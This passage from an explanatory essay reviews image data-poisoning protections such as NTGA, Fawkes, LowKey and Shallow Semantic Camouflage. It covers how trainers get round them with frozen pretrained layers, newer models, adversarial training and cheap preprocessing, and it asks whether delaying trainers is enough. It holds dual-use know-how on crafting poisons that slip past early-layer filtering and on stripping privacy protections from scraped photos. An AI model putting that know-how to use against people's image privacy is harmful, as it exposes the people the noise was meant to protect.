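Li and colleagues did not test NTGA, but Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) did in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They divided a pretrained ResNet-18 into four blocks, from input to output, and froze some of them while fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

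| Pretrained blocks kept fixed | Clean data | NTGA data |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 93.40% | 11.83% |
| 3 and 4 | 93.42% | 14.57% |
| 1 | 95.21% | 29.34% |
| 2 and 3 | 95.06% | 39.81% |
| 1 and 2 | 90.54% | 67.12% |

Fixing the two blocks nearest the output hardly helped the victim, but fixing the two nearest the input restored most of its accuracy. The figure for training from scratch is surprisingly low, given that Yuan and Wu's own best result for a ResNet18 was 33.29%. The two descriptions don't explain the gap.

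The table also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, whose networks resisted poison even with no layers fixed. A difference in learning rate may explain this. Li and colleagues used a low rate of 0.001, which keeps the early layers close to their pretrained state. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fine-tuned their ResNet50 at the same rate, and its accuracy under NTGA was 55.32%. At a higher rate, the early layers can change enough to pick up the noise. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues describe their schedule only as standard.

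Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to filtering by the early layers. To first order, noise $\delta$ changes the output $\Phi$ of these layers by $\nabla_x\Phi(x)\cdot\delta$, which is small if they don't respond to patterns like $\delta$. Early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to broad shapes and gradual changes, while most of the poisons have relatively more energy in fine detail. With the early layers frozen, the features of a clean picture and its altered copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. NTGA's noise varies more slowly across the picture when its training time $t$ is short, so a short-$t$ version might pass the filter more easily, but Wang and colleagues don't compare different values of $t$.

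Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) keeps the correlations between early-layer features close to those of clean images, so that the noise passes through and misleads the later layers. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers to 32.96%, compared with 66.77% for NTGA. SSC was less effective when its developers pretrained the victim with extra pressure on the early layers to recognize objects. In the most extreme version of this pretraining, accuracy rose to 55.29% under SSC and 77.23% under NTGA.

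If the victim starts from pretrained weights, the owner must guess which ones too. Wang and colleagues also computed noise for one set of ImageNet weights. With this noise, a victim that started from those weights reached only 28% accuracy, but victims that started from other pretrained weights reached 45% or more, because the noise had overfitted to the surrogate's weights.

### Who moves last

So far, owners have responded only to published defences. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that owners can't win this arms race. An owner alters a picture once, before publishing it. After a scraper copies the picture, the owner can't change the noise on that copy, but the trainer can still choose a method later, knowing what the owner did.

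They describe this as a game in rounds. In each round, users publish newly altered pictures and the trainer adds them to a growing collection. If the trainer finds a method that resists all the noise used so far, they can train on only the pictures collected up to that point. Better noise in later rounds doesn't help, because faces change slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. To stay protected, a user would need their first pictures to defeat every method invented for years afterward.

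The trainer can defeat the noise without studying it, simply by using a different model. Fawkes, a tool for altering portraits that was released in July 2020 and downloaded more than 500,000 times, did not work against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, failed against a model built on OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey.

A trainer who does not want to wait can use the poisoning tool to train a more resistant model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on public pictures of celebrities and trained a network to recognize the same people in the original and altered versions. They then tested it on pictures of other people. According to ICLR Blogposts, before this training the tools caused errors on 55% to 77% of their users' clean test pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterward, the error rate was 5%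 to 8% for everyone. A separate detector found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. Yuan and Wu have released their code and poisoned datasets, so a trainer could prepare for NTGA in the same way.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues discuss making each user's noise depend on a secret random choice, so that a network that had adapted to one user's noise might not resist another's. They call designing such noise an open problem, and the noise would not stop a trainer who simply waits.

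The paper tests two tools in one use, but applies its conclusion to any poisoning strategy for face recognition. This is unproven, although the clean-label condition supports it. People must still be able to recognize what an altered picture shows, so the noise does not fool human vision, and future networks may come closer to seeing as people do.

#### Whether raising the cost is enough

The owner of the pictures may not need permanent protection, because a sensible trainer will leave them out if removing the noise takes more effort than they are worth. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as needing a lot of computation, and purification as dependent on complex models and a lot of additional data.

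How well this reply works depends on what the trainer wants. Someone building a general classifier can drop one owner's pictures and lose almost no accuracy. Leaving out four fifths of CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of Huang, Ma and colleagues' network by only about 11 points, and most owners hold a far smaller share of the training data. A company that wants to recognize one particular person has no substitute for pictures of that person, so it has more reason to pay.

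Some defences also take little time or money. Grayscale conversion and JPEG compression take a fraction of a second per picture, and starting from a pretrained network normally saves the trainer money. An owner who wants to make training more expensive therefore needs noise that survives at least these defences, and the published version of NTGA does not produce such noise. Defences can also become cheaper after the owner has published the pictures, and a trainer who has kept the pictures can try again.

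Delay may still be useful when data lose their value quickly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as users' only hope, but ICLR Blogposts argues for technical protection as a stopgap because legislation moves slowly and differs between countries. The stopgap helps people who would have posted their pictures anyway, but those who post only because they trust the noise to protect them end up with less privacy than if they had kept the pictures offline.
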